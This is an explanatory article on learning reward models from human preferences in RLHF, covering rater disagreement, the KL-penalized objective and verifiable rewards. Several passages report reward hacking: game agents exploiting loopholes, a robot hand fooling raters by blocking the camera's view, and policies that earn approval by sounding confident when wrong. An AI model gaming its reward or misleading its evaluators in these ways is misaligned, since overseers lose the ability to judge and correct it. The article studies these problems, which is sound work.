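# Learning Reward Models from Subjective Human Preferences

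## Why a reward function is hard to write and what RLHF uses instead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems do. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for good behaviour. People compare examples of the system's output, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical score, and developers then train the system to raise that score. The method grew out of experiments with simulated robots and video games and became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of post-training, the stages that turn a model which only continues web text into a usable assistant.

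### Policy, reward and expected reward

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. Lambert introduces it with a thermostat that should hold a room at 70°F. At each step the thermostat reads the temperature (the state), switches the heater on or off (the action), and receives a number (the reward), which is 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is more or less random and the temperature swings wildly. The training algorithm makes actions that led to reward more likely, and after many attempts the heater comes on when the room is cold and goes off when it is warm. The thermostat learned this behaviour from the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to behaviour, which is the only part the designer wrote.

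For a language model the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. The policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses y to a prompt x. One response normally ends the episode, so there are no later rewards to add up. Training tries to raise the expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The expected reward is the average score that the reward function r gives when the policy writes a response y to a prompt x drawn from the training collection D. Suppose that for some prompt the policy writes response A with probability 0.7 and response B with probability 0.3, and that r scores them 1 and 3. The expected reward for this prompt is 1.6, and moving all the probability onto B raises it to 3. The calculation would be the same if B were in fact the worse response.

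### Trying to write the formula

Take the prompt "Write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father died last week", and try to write r.

Simple rules for scoring a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died can give high rewards to bad letters. If the reward rises with word count up to 250 words, because a two-line note looks careless, a letter that says "I was so sorry to hear your news" in twelve slightly different ways gets full marks. Software can instead rate how warm or positive the text is, but then the highest score goes to a letter congratulating the colleague on the start of an exciting new chapter, and reversing the sign rewards a page of despair. If the reward depends on words and phrases such as "sorry", "loss", "your father" and "thinking of you", a string of stock phrases in any order scores well.

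A reward that combines length, warmth and keywords excludes these letters but still allows other bad ones. A letter of the right length and warmth, with every keyword in place, can still recount a fond memory of a man the writer never met. The designer could penalize invented memories if there were a way to detect them, but would then have to watch for other flaws.

Researchers call this reward hacking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines it as exploiting loopholes in a reward, so that the reward is high but the outcome is one that nobody wanted. Its examples include game-playing agents that collect intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that leave a game early to avoid losing points. This can happen without anything like an intention to cheat, because an algorithm that searches for high-scoring behaviour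 will find whatever scores highly. A formula that tracks quality well among ordinary letters may track it badly among the letters the search finds.

### Stating, measuring and agreeing on the goal

More work on the formula would help less than one might hope, because three different things stand in the way.

People cannot state the goal precisely. Someone who knows a good condolence letter when they read it could give some advice about writing one, such as being brief and mentioning the person by name, but every piece of advice has exceptions, and a letter can follow all of it and still be bad. Physical tasks have the same problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot learning to scramble an egg, where it is unclear how to write a suitable reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings. Lambert, Gilbert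 and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, think that the move to language made the problem worse. Reinforcement learning took its tools from control theory, where success usually has a clear definition, such as using the least energy, but values expressed in language are often inherently vague.

People can sometimes state a goal that they can't measure. A letter may be meant to comfort its reader, but the comfort happens in the reader's mind, perhaps weeks later, and training needs a number now. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They wanted honest models, but honesty depends on whether a model's output matches what it "believes", and they couldn't read those beliefs. They measured truthfulness instead, partly by counting invented facts.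 They also began by asking raters whether a response was potentially harmful, but stopped because answering took too much guessing about how customers would use the text.

The goal also changes with the person and the occasion. One bereaved colleague would welcome a line of scripture that another would resent, and a letter that suits a close friend is too familiar for a client. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* points out that the best length for a summary depends on what the summary is for. A classical reward function returns one fixed value for a given state and action, but Lambert and colleagues object that human preferences drift over time, so the same response can deserve different scores from the same person.

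These obstacles are separate, so a method can remove one without removing the others. For example, "the patient is alive in ten years" is easy to state, but it can't be used to score a training run today because the outcome isn't known yet. RLHF directly addresses the difficulty of stating the goal. It helps with measurement only to the extent that raters can judge quality from what they see on the screen. In its usual form, it also fits a single score to all the raters' judgements, regardless of who the raters are or what they had in mind.

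### In what sense the preferences are implicit

RLHF can work without a formula for the reward because people can choose between two outputs without being able to state the rule they use. Native speakers reject a malformed sentence at once, though they often cannot say what is wrong with it. Similarly, someone shown two letters of condolence may choose the better one in a few seconds, even if they could not define a good letter after an hour's thought.

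Gwern's essay *GPT 2 preference learning* applies the idea to machine-written poetry. Standard training teaches a language model to produce text that resembles its training text, but readers want text they like. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who imagined a neural network that recovers the artistic preferences of hundreds of experts from the preferences they express. He considered how well it would do an open empirical question.

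"Implicit" here describes the rule behind the rater's choices, which are themselves explicit because somebody asked for them. Implicit feedback, by contrast, is evidence from behaviour that nobody requested as a judgement, such as edits or reading time. Inferring a rule from choices has an older history in economics, where it is called revealed preference, and it rests on debatable assumptions. Lambert and colleagues list some of these, including that preferences exist, that any preference can be expressed as a quantity, and that a higher score corresponds to better behaviour. They note that some behavioural economists deny that preferences exist as things people have, and treat them as a convenient summary of habits, norms and duties. RLHF can proceed without settling that dispute. It needs choices regular enough for a model to predict, and a model can predict choices fairly well without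 any guarantee that a single scale of value lies behind them.

People can also make wrong choices without noticing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which raters watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the object and the raters' viewpoint, which looked like a grasp on the screen, and the raters approved it.

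### The 2017 experiments

Most later papers build on the work of Christiano and colleagues, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. Others had already learned rewards from human judgements in simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues wanted to reduce the human feedback required enough to use the approach in deep reinforcement learning, where a policy may need thousands of hours of simulated experience, more than any person could score. They also wanted to cover tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but can't demonstrate it, which rules out learning by imitation. For example, few people could control the joints of a one-legged robot well enough to make it somersault.

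Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted in the simulator and trained to raise the reward predicted by the current reward model. The system picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour and sent them to a person, who marked one clip as better, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The system also repeatedly refitted the reward model, a set of neural networks, to all the comparisons so far. It used the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a larger gap in total reward makes a choice more predictable. The person compared clips rather than scoring them because people had proved more consistent at comparing.

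Most of the tests used tasks that already had a reward function, which was hidden from the policy and used only to measure success afterwards. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the policy close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. In Qbert the policy never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because the raters rewarded progress towards overtaking other cars and the game's score does not. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost an estimated $36, compared with about $25 for computing. Each result with human raters comes from a single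 run, which weakens the evidence.

The best-known result came from a task with no reward function to check against. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the post that announced the work, describes the resulting backflip as "a lot less elegant". That is a judgment of a video by people with a stake in the work, and the researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves. Still, the hand-written reward took longer to produce than the comparisons did.

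The same paper describes a failure that occurred when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training. The policy for Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The early clips showed only unskilled play, so once the policy's behaviour changed, the reward model was scoring situations on which it had no data.

### The standard pipeline for language models

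*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) extended the approach to text. Raters picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their picks, and the language model was trained to produce text that the reward model scored highly. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues used what became the standard version to turn GPT-3, a model that continues text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

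Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some they wrote themselves, and GPT-3 was then trained to imitate those responses. The resulting model is later used as the starting point for the policy and as the fixed reference for measuring how far the policy drifts during training.

Raters then ranked between four and nine model responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking gathers comparisons quickly, because a ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model learns from these pairs. It starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with the last layer changed so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of predicting the next word.

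In the last stage, the policy generates responses to 31,000 prompts that have no human labels, the reward model scores each response, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm uses the scores to adjust the policy. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons of the improved policy's responses, though most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were of responses from the supervised models.

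Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's responses to those of the equally large GPT-3 about 85% of the time. They even preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. The paper acknowledges that the model follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly the hired raters and the researchers who instructed them. The raters had not written the customers' prompts, so they had to guess what the customers wanted.

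### The objective and its penalty

Policy training in RLHF maximises the expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here π is the policy in training, D the collection of prompts, x a prompt and y a response. The term r(x, y) is now the reward model's score, which makes it a proxy reward: a number that stands for quality and is not the same thing. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

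$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The penalty is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the policy being trained favours responses that the reference policy would rarely produce. The developer chooses the number β, which sets how heavily the penalty counts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how implementations estimate the penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) from the difference between the two policies' log-probabilities, and add the reward model's score once, at the end of the response.

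The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation, fitted to responses roughly like those the reference policy writes. Its scores for very different text are unreliable. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained without the penalty often produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly.

A little algebra shows what the penalty does. For a given prompt, the policy that maximises the objective is

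$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. (Put this into the objective and it becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π equals π*.) So the ideal outcome of training is the reference policy with its probabilities reweighted by the exponential of the score. A response that the reference policy could never produce stays impossible, whatever its score.

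In the letter example, suppose the reference policy writes a plain, decent letter 99% of the time and a letter with an invented memory 1% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the invented memory one point higher. With β = 0.5, the best policy under the objective writes the bad letter about 7% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so more than 99% of the time. A large β therefore limits the damage from an error in the reward model, but it equally limits how much more often the policy writes a letter that deserves its extra point.

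### Where a program can check the answer

Some tasks don't need a reward model learned from human preferences. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare the model's final answer with it and return 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. If the task is to write code, the program can run tests. Lambert presents this approach, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the newest stage of post-training. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model Tülu 3 on about a million preference pairs, then used this approach on about 10,000 prompts. The training of DeepSeek R1, a model that learned to reason at length before it answers, relied on the approach at a much larger scale.

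A mechanical check avoids the three difficulties because somebody has already resolved them for that task. If the goal is a final answer of 42, a program can check for it, and the result doesn't depend on who is asking. But such checks cover only what they test. Code that passes every test may be unreadable, and a correct answer may come with an explanation that no pupil could follow. A letter of condolence has no answer key. The last stage of DeepSeek's recipe accordingly combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests.

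How much of the work is open-ended depends on the users. Ouyang and colleagues sorted customer prompts by type and found that about 57% were open-ended generation or brainstorming, while about 18% were classification or question answering, which are easier to score automatically. The prompts came from one company's early customers, before people gave language models long programming jobs, so the share of work that can be checked automatically may well be larger now.

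### Which problems better practice can fix

Casper and colleagues divide the known problems of RLHF into tractable ones, which better methods within RLHF could deal with, and fundamental ones, which only a method other than RLHF could overcome. For fundamental problems, developers must either avoid RLHF or make up for the weakness with other safeguards.

The survey classes mistakes from haste or boredom as tractable, because paying per item encourages raters to cut corners and a developer can change the payment. Selecting raters who resemble the population is difficult but also tractable. The limits of human judgement are classed as fundamental. In one study it cites, people who checked machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with no time limit. A related problem is that the reward model learns what people approve of rather than what benefits them, so a policy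 can earn approval by sounding confident when it is wrong. The survey also classes reward hacking as fundamental, because every learned reward is imperfect and strong optimisation finds the imperfections. It says the same of trying to capture one person's shifting, context-dependent values in a reward function, or to make a single function represent a whole society, since the majority wins whenever raters disagree.

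The survey acknowledges that the line is soft and depends partly on how broadly RLHF is defined. It defines RLHF as feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. That definition allows a separate reward model for each person or group, and the survey recommends methods that model several evaluators. The objection to a single reward function for everybody therefore applies to common practice, which developers could change. The limit on human judgement is harder to overcome. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a persuasive one, their comparisons do not contain the difference, and fitting the reward model better will not recover it.

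## What a preference judgement records and why it varies

Many preference datasets record which response a rater chose but not who the rater was or what they were trying to judge. To use such a choice as evidence of quality, a developer has to assume that the rater has a preference between the two responses, that the task captures that preference, and that when raters disagree, pooling their answers recovers a true signal (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*).

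Most researchers who study disagreement question the assumption about pooling answers. Ghafouri and colleagues want to check the other two assumptions first, since a better way of combining answers won't help if the people who gave them had no preference. They accept that all three assumptions hold reasonably well when one response is clearly better, but doubt them for judgements of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and similar matters.

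### Settled, constructed and missing preferences

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same survey question months apart were barely related. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Such answers, known as non-attitudes, contain no information about what people value. A constructed preference contains some, but the rater puts it together on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a different wording or setting can change the answer. A settled preference stays much the same over time and across wordings, and it predicts what the person does.

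Ghafouri and colleagues looked for all of these in scores from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which people rated chatbot responses from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as mistakes in doing the task and 1 as a real but unsettled view. When a chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", one person scored the reply 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

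These percentages cover only the inconsistent scores. Among all 683 pairs of closely similar items scored by the same person, about 20% had scores 15 or more points apart. Some of the gaps may also have arisen because participants scored several responses side by side, and a plain greeting looks worse next to a livelier one.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people had scored how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues selected three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. Raters usually scored the two versions within 15 points of each other, but 17% of the time the scores were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Less consistent raters also gave harm scores that were 13 points lower on average, and dropping the least consistent raters changed the majority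 verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a bias towards leniency. Part of the difference may come from the scale, though, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

Checks of this kind can't catch a rater who consistently understands the question differently from other raters. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, another supportive, and a third practical, and each can give the same answer every time.

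### Two medical answers and three judges

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "I've had a headache most days since spring. Ibuprofen helps for a few hours. Could it be something serious?" Answer A is short and kind. It says that most recurring headaches are harmless and that it's fine to keep taking the ibuprofen, suggests more sleep and water, and recommends seeing a doctor if the headaches get worse. Answer B is three times as long. It lists the symptoms that need urgent care, such as sudden severe pain or weakness on one side of the body. Its last paragraph explains that taking painkillers on most days can keep headaches going.

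The patient, reading at two in the morning, prefers A because it answers the question and the list of symptoms in B is frightening. A doctor prefers B because the advice about ibuprofen in A could be making the headaches worse. A hired rater has many comparisons to get through and instructions to put helpfulness first. Both answers look accurate to the rater, who skims the end of B and picks A because it is clear and to the point.

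The dataset now holds two votes for A and one for B, and a reward model trained on them will tend to score A higher. But the patient judged comfort, the doctor judged a medical fact, and the rater judged clarity without finishing one of the answers. All of this is hidden context, which means anything that affected a judgement but is missing from the data.

More information would resolve some of the disagreement. If the patient and the rater knew about the painkillers, both might switch to B. Other disagreement might remain, because the patient could reasonably want the warning about ibuprofen without the alarming list, and the doctor could reasonably insist on the list. A comparison between A and B can't record either of these wishes.

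### What raters disagree about

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for reasons like these in two datasets for which they could obtain every rater's answer. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters who scored the two responses separately from 1 to 5. Leaving out pairs where nobody felt strongly, raters disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who thought it significantly better.

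The researchers read 100 disputed pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement in four groups. The table gives the share of disputed pairs that showed each cause, and one pair can have several.

| Group | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
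| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts and other errors | 14% | 24% |

The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" is underspecified. One response described itself as a robust and scalable server, while the other displayed a database command line and waited. Both are fair readings of the request. Raters can also disagree about length when the question is clear. Two responses to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and raters split over which they wanted. Such a split is compatible with trained reward models having a general bias towards longer responses, since a sizeable minority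 of raters can disagree with the majority about length.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than error. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the raters. From the responses alone, a rater who carelessly rejected a long response can't be distinguished from one who dislikes length. Three of the researchers also labelled 50 further disputed pairs from each dataset, and they agreed with one another only moderately.

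### Values, topic and place

PRISM, the source of the "Hello" scores, was designed to collect judgements on subjects where people's values differ. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries, including British and American samples that roughly matched the census. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they wanted from a language model. They then held up to six conversations: two on any subject, two about something that reflected their values, and two about something people around them would disagree on. Up to four of the 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Nobody told them what a good response was. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored responses.

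The ranking of the models changed with the subject of the conversation. The open model zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and badly in ordinary ones, and claude-2 did the reverse. The ranking also changed with region. Palm-2 ranked four places lower among American participants than overall, and mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among African ones. Chance probably explains some of this, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. But the seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked "Does God exist?" or a close variant also differed in what they liked, even though they had asked the same thing.

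No model suited everyone. In the American sample, the most popular model had a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% by chance. Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small group choose one model for the whole population. When 100 white Americans chose, average satisfaction across the full sample stayed about the same, but non-white participants were less satisfied than when a representative group chose.

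PRISM also has evidence on whether people's general preferences carry over to particular cases. What participants said they valued in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response, though the survey wording or the limits of the models could partly explain this.

PRISM's data is limited because the participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and the researchers used models from 2023 and instructed them to answer in 50 words or fewer. Each conversation belonged to one participant, so PRISM doesn't directly measure how often two people disagree about the same pair of responses.

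### Expertise

One could hire doctors to judge cases like the headache example. MultiPref gives some idea of how much difference expertise makes, because two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of responses. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) took the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. Expertise may explain only part of this gap, because another two crowdworkers would also sometimes differ from the first two, and Jha doesn't report how often. Across the full dataset, the two experts gave different verdicts from each other on half the pairs.

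*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studied disagreement among specialists in more detail. Four language models wrote 360 responses to invented messages about mental health. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated every response on eight scales from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor on all eight scales. The researchers measured it with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses. Values below 0.40 are commonly considered poor. The results ranged from 0.087, for how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system, to 0.295, for active listening. The psychiatrists differed most over responses about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts, where mistakes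 could do serious harm, and least over those about ADHD.

In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a coherent approach. One first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, and thought a safe but cold response might drive them away. The third put cultural context first and wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Few responses included this reminder, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of the responses a 2 out of 5 on the scale for limits. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging the three sets of scores produces a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds.

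The study had only one psychiatrist per approach, so it is hard to tell whether their scores differed because of clinical philosophy or a personal habit of marking high or low. People can also find good reasons for their scores after the fact. The study used ratings, while most reward models learn from comparisons. A strict rater and a lenient one can disagree about every score and still prefer the same response in every pair, so the three psychiatrists might have agreed more if they had compared responses.

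### Instructions and interface

Other evidence suggests that format does matter in this way. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgements from experts both as ratings and as comparisons. Some experts gave the highest or lowest score in 10% of their ratings, and others in up to 81%. Their rankings were closer to the group's when they made comparisons. Individual correlations with the consensus ranged from 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and from 0.71 to 0.87 for ratings. Personal habits still affected the comparisons, as some experts never declared a tie and others did so in up to a quarter of cases.

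A change in instructions can reverse a rater's judgement even if the rater's own view stays the same. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to prioritise helpfulness to the user when labelling training data for InstructGPT, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Given a dangerous request, a rater who followed the instructions could therefore prefer the response that complied when labelling training data and the one that refused when doing the final evaluations. If a dataset mixed these judgements without recording which instructions applied, the rater would seem inconsistent.

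### How people read before they choose

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded what raters read while deciding. They took 1,000 pairs of responses from an older preference dataset and recruited 300 people online to judge ten pairs each, so three people saw each pair. The text was blurry until the rater moved the mouse over it, so the resulting dataset, PreferRead, records their reading word by word.

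Raters read the beginnings of responses more thoroughly than the ends. They skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected and 16 of the one they chose. In 54% of trials they re-read text, most often in the response they chose, perhaps to confirm the decision. Raters who re-read tended to agree more with the other raters. Those who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less, which is consistent with being unsure.

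Skimming did not predict disagreement. Raters who agreed had uncovered 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for raters who disagreed. That may be because raters can often recognise a bad response early. But agreement is a poor test of whether skimming affects judgements, because three raters who all miss the warning about painkillers in the last paragraph can still agree. The blurred text may also have made raters skip more than they normally would, since some participants in a pilot complained that it slowed them down.

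The order of the responses made no detectable difference in PreferRead, where each response was equally likely to appear in either position, but one study with short texts can't rule out an effect elsewhere. Order does matter when language models judge the responses. The three models that Jha tested reversed their verdict on between 24% and 45% of pairs when the two responses swapped places.

A rater's preferences can also drift within a single session, yet Lambert points out that reward models are trained as if a long run of one person's judgements were independent. Fatigue is an obvious possible cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit labels for distortions from the rater's changing condition, but presents such distortion as a possibility to investigate. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) reports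 a small test over a longer period, in which one rater scored the same images twice, six months apart. The scores were only moderately consistent, with a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The rater seemed to have become more alert to errors in how the images represented people. If so, the later scores may well be better, and averaging them with the earlier ones would lose some of that improvement.

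### How often raters agree

For InstructGPT in 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that two raters who produced training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Raters in a separate group, who had not taken the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Agreement is similar in newer datasets with several labels per item. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgements on each pair from 16 graduates who had passed a qualification test, and average agreement was 67.0%. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement on 300 samples, above the usual 60% to 75%.

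Agreement between raters depends heavily on the type of question. In *HREF*, it ranged from 59.5% to 74.3% across eleven kinds of task. The raters for *RMB* (2024), all students, agreed on 86% of judgements about harmlessness and 70% of those about helpfulness. In *PairPref* (2026), a test of whether an assistant should apply something it remembers about a user, two people agreed 99.25% of the time on whether a remembered preference was relevant to a request. When asked to mark all the acceptable replies, they chose exactly the same set only 62% of the time. It is harder to agree on a whole set than on a yes or no, but deciding which replies are acceptable also leaves more to judgement.

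Agreement percentages sound better than they are, because two people who choose between two responses at random agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate that chance would produce. Agreement of 73% between two equally likely choices gives a kappa of 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. A version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses is 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, raters picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with their hired raters 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries.

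### Noise to average out or information to keep

Disagreement between raters may be error around a right answer. If so, each rater is slightly unreliable, and the majority answer of several raters is more reliable than one rater's answer. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) has some of the best evidence for this view. Two raters agreed with each other 72% of the time. A single rater also agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, but the most common answer of three raters agreed with them 77% of the time.

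A simple model of noise predicts almost exactly that. Suppose every judgement is right with probability p, and that errors are independent. Two judgements agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$p^2+(1-p)^2=0.72,\qquad p\approx 0.83$$

The majority of three such raters is right about 92% of the time, so it should agree about 78% of the time with a researcher who is also right 83% of the time.

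The same agreement rates can arise when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose that for every pair, 83% of people sincerely prefer one summary and 17% sincerely prefer the other. Two people picked at random would agree 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three people would match a fourth person's choice 78% of the time. A developer should discard the minority's answers if they are mistakes, but here they are the real preferences of one person in six. Agreement rates alone don't show whether people made mistakes or sincerely disagreed, though other data can, such as repeat judgements by the same person.

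In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue for keeping the disagreement. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge responses to questions drawn from local online discussions. For each question, three participants each marked three responses as acceptable or not, with a written reason, and could accept all of them or none. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted more than one response, and a method that keeps only the most popular response would have discarded the others.

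That percentage shows that people will often accept several responses when the form allows it, which a forced choice conceals. It doesn't show that the choices followed shared cultural outlooks. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more with majority support. The evidence for shared outlooks is the written reasons and cases such as the date of Malaysia's independence. People can reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore joined it to form Malaysia.

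Whether averaging is appropriate depends on the item. It suits slips of attention and close calls between similar responses, which *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* identifies as a source of disagreement even among raters who understand the task the same way. It also does little harm when the aim is an overall ranking of a few models. Jha found that experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in MultiPref identically, despite the reversals on individual pairs. With ten models, however, Jha estimates an 86% chance that at least one would change rank. Jha also suspects, but did not test, that reward models benefit less from reversals cancelling out, since they learn from labels pair by pair.

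Disagreement is worth keeping in preference data when people want different things or read the request differently. For example, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, by different models, and asks which is better. A thousand votes would show which poem is more popular, but a reader who preferred the other would not be wrong. When people disagree because the prompt is underspecified, the best response may be to ask the user a question. Some reward models can represent these disagreements by predicting the spread of opinion as well as its average.

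The doctor's vote in the headache example reflects knowledge that the patient and the hired rater lack, so it is neither a matter of taste nor noise. If a developer adds a hundred more hired raters who all skim the last paragraph, the majority for A grows and the statistics look more reliable, but the ibuprofen advice is just as bad.

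## Choosing which feedback to collect

In the headache example, a forced choice between A and B doesn't record the ibuprofen warning or whether the doctor thought both answers were poor. The doctor would probably have mentioned the warning if asked for a sentence of explanation, and might have given both answers a 2 out of 5 if asked to rate them.

### What each form records

| Form | What it shows | What it leaves out | Effort for the rater |
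|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | Which of two responses the person puts first | How much better it is, and whether either is good | Low |
| Ranking | An order for several responses | The size of the gaps | Moderate, but low per pair |
| Rating | A level of quality | What the person's scale means to anyone else | Low, after practice |
| Strength of preference | An order and a rough gap | Whether "much better" means the same to everyone | Slightly above a plain choice |
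| Tie or abstain | That the person has no preference or can't judge | Which of these it is, if both share one button | Very low |
| Written critique | Reasons, and sometimes a correction | A number | High |
| Live approval | A reaction to behaviour as it happens | The standard behind the reaction | Constant attention |

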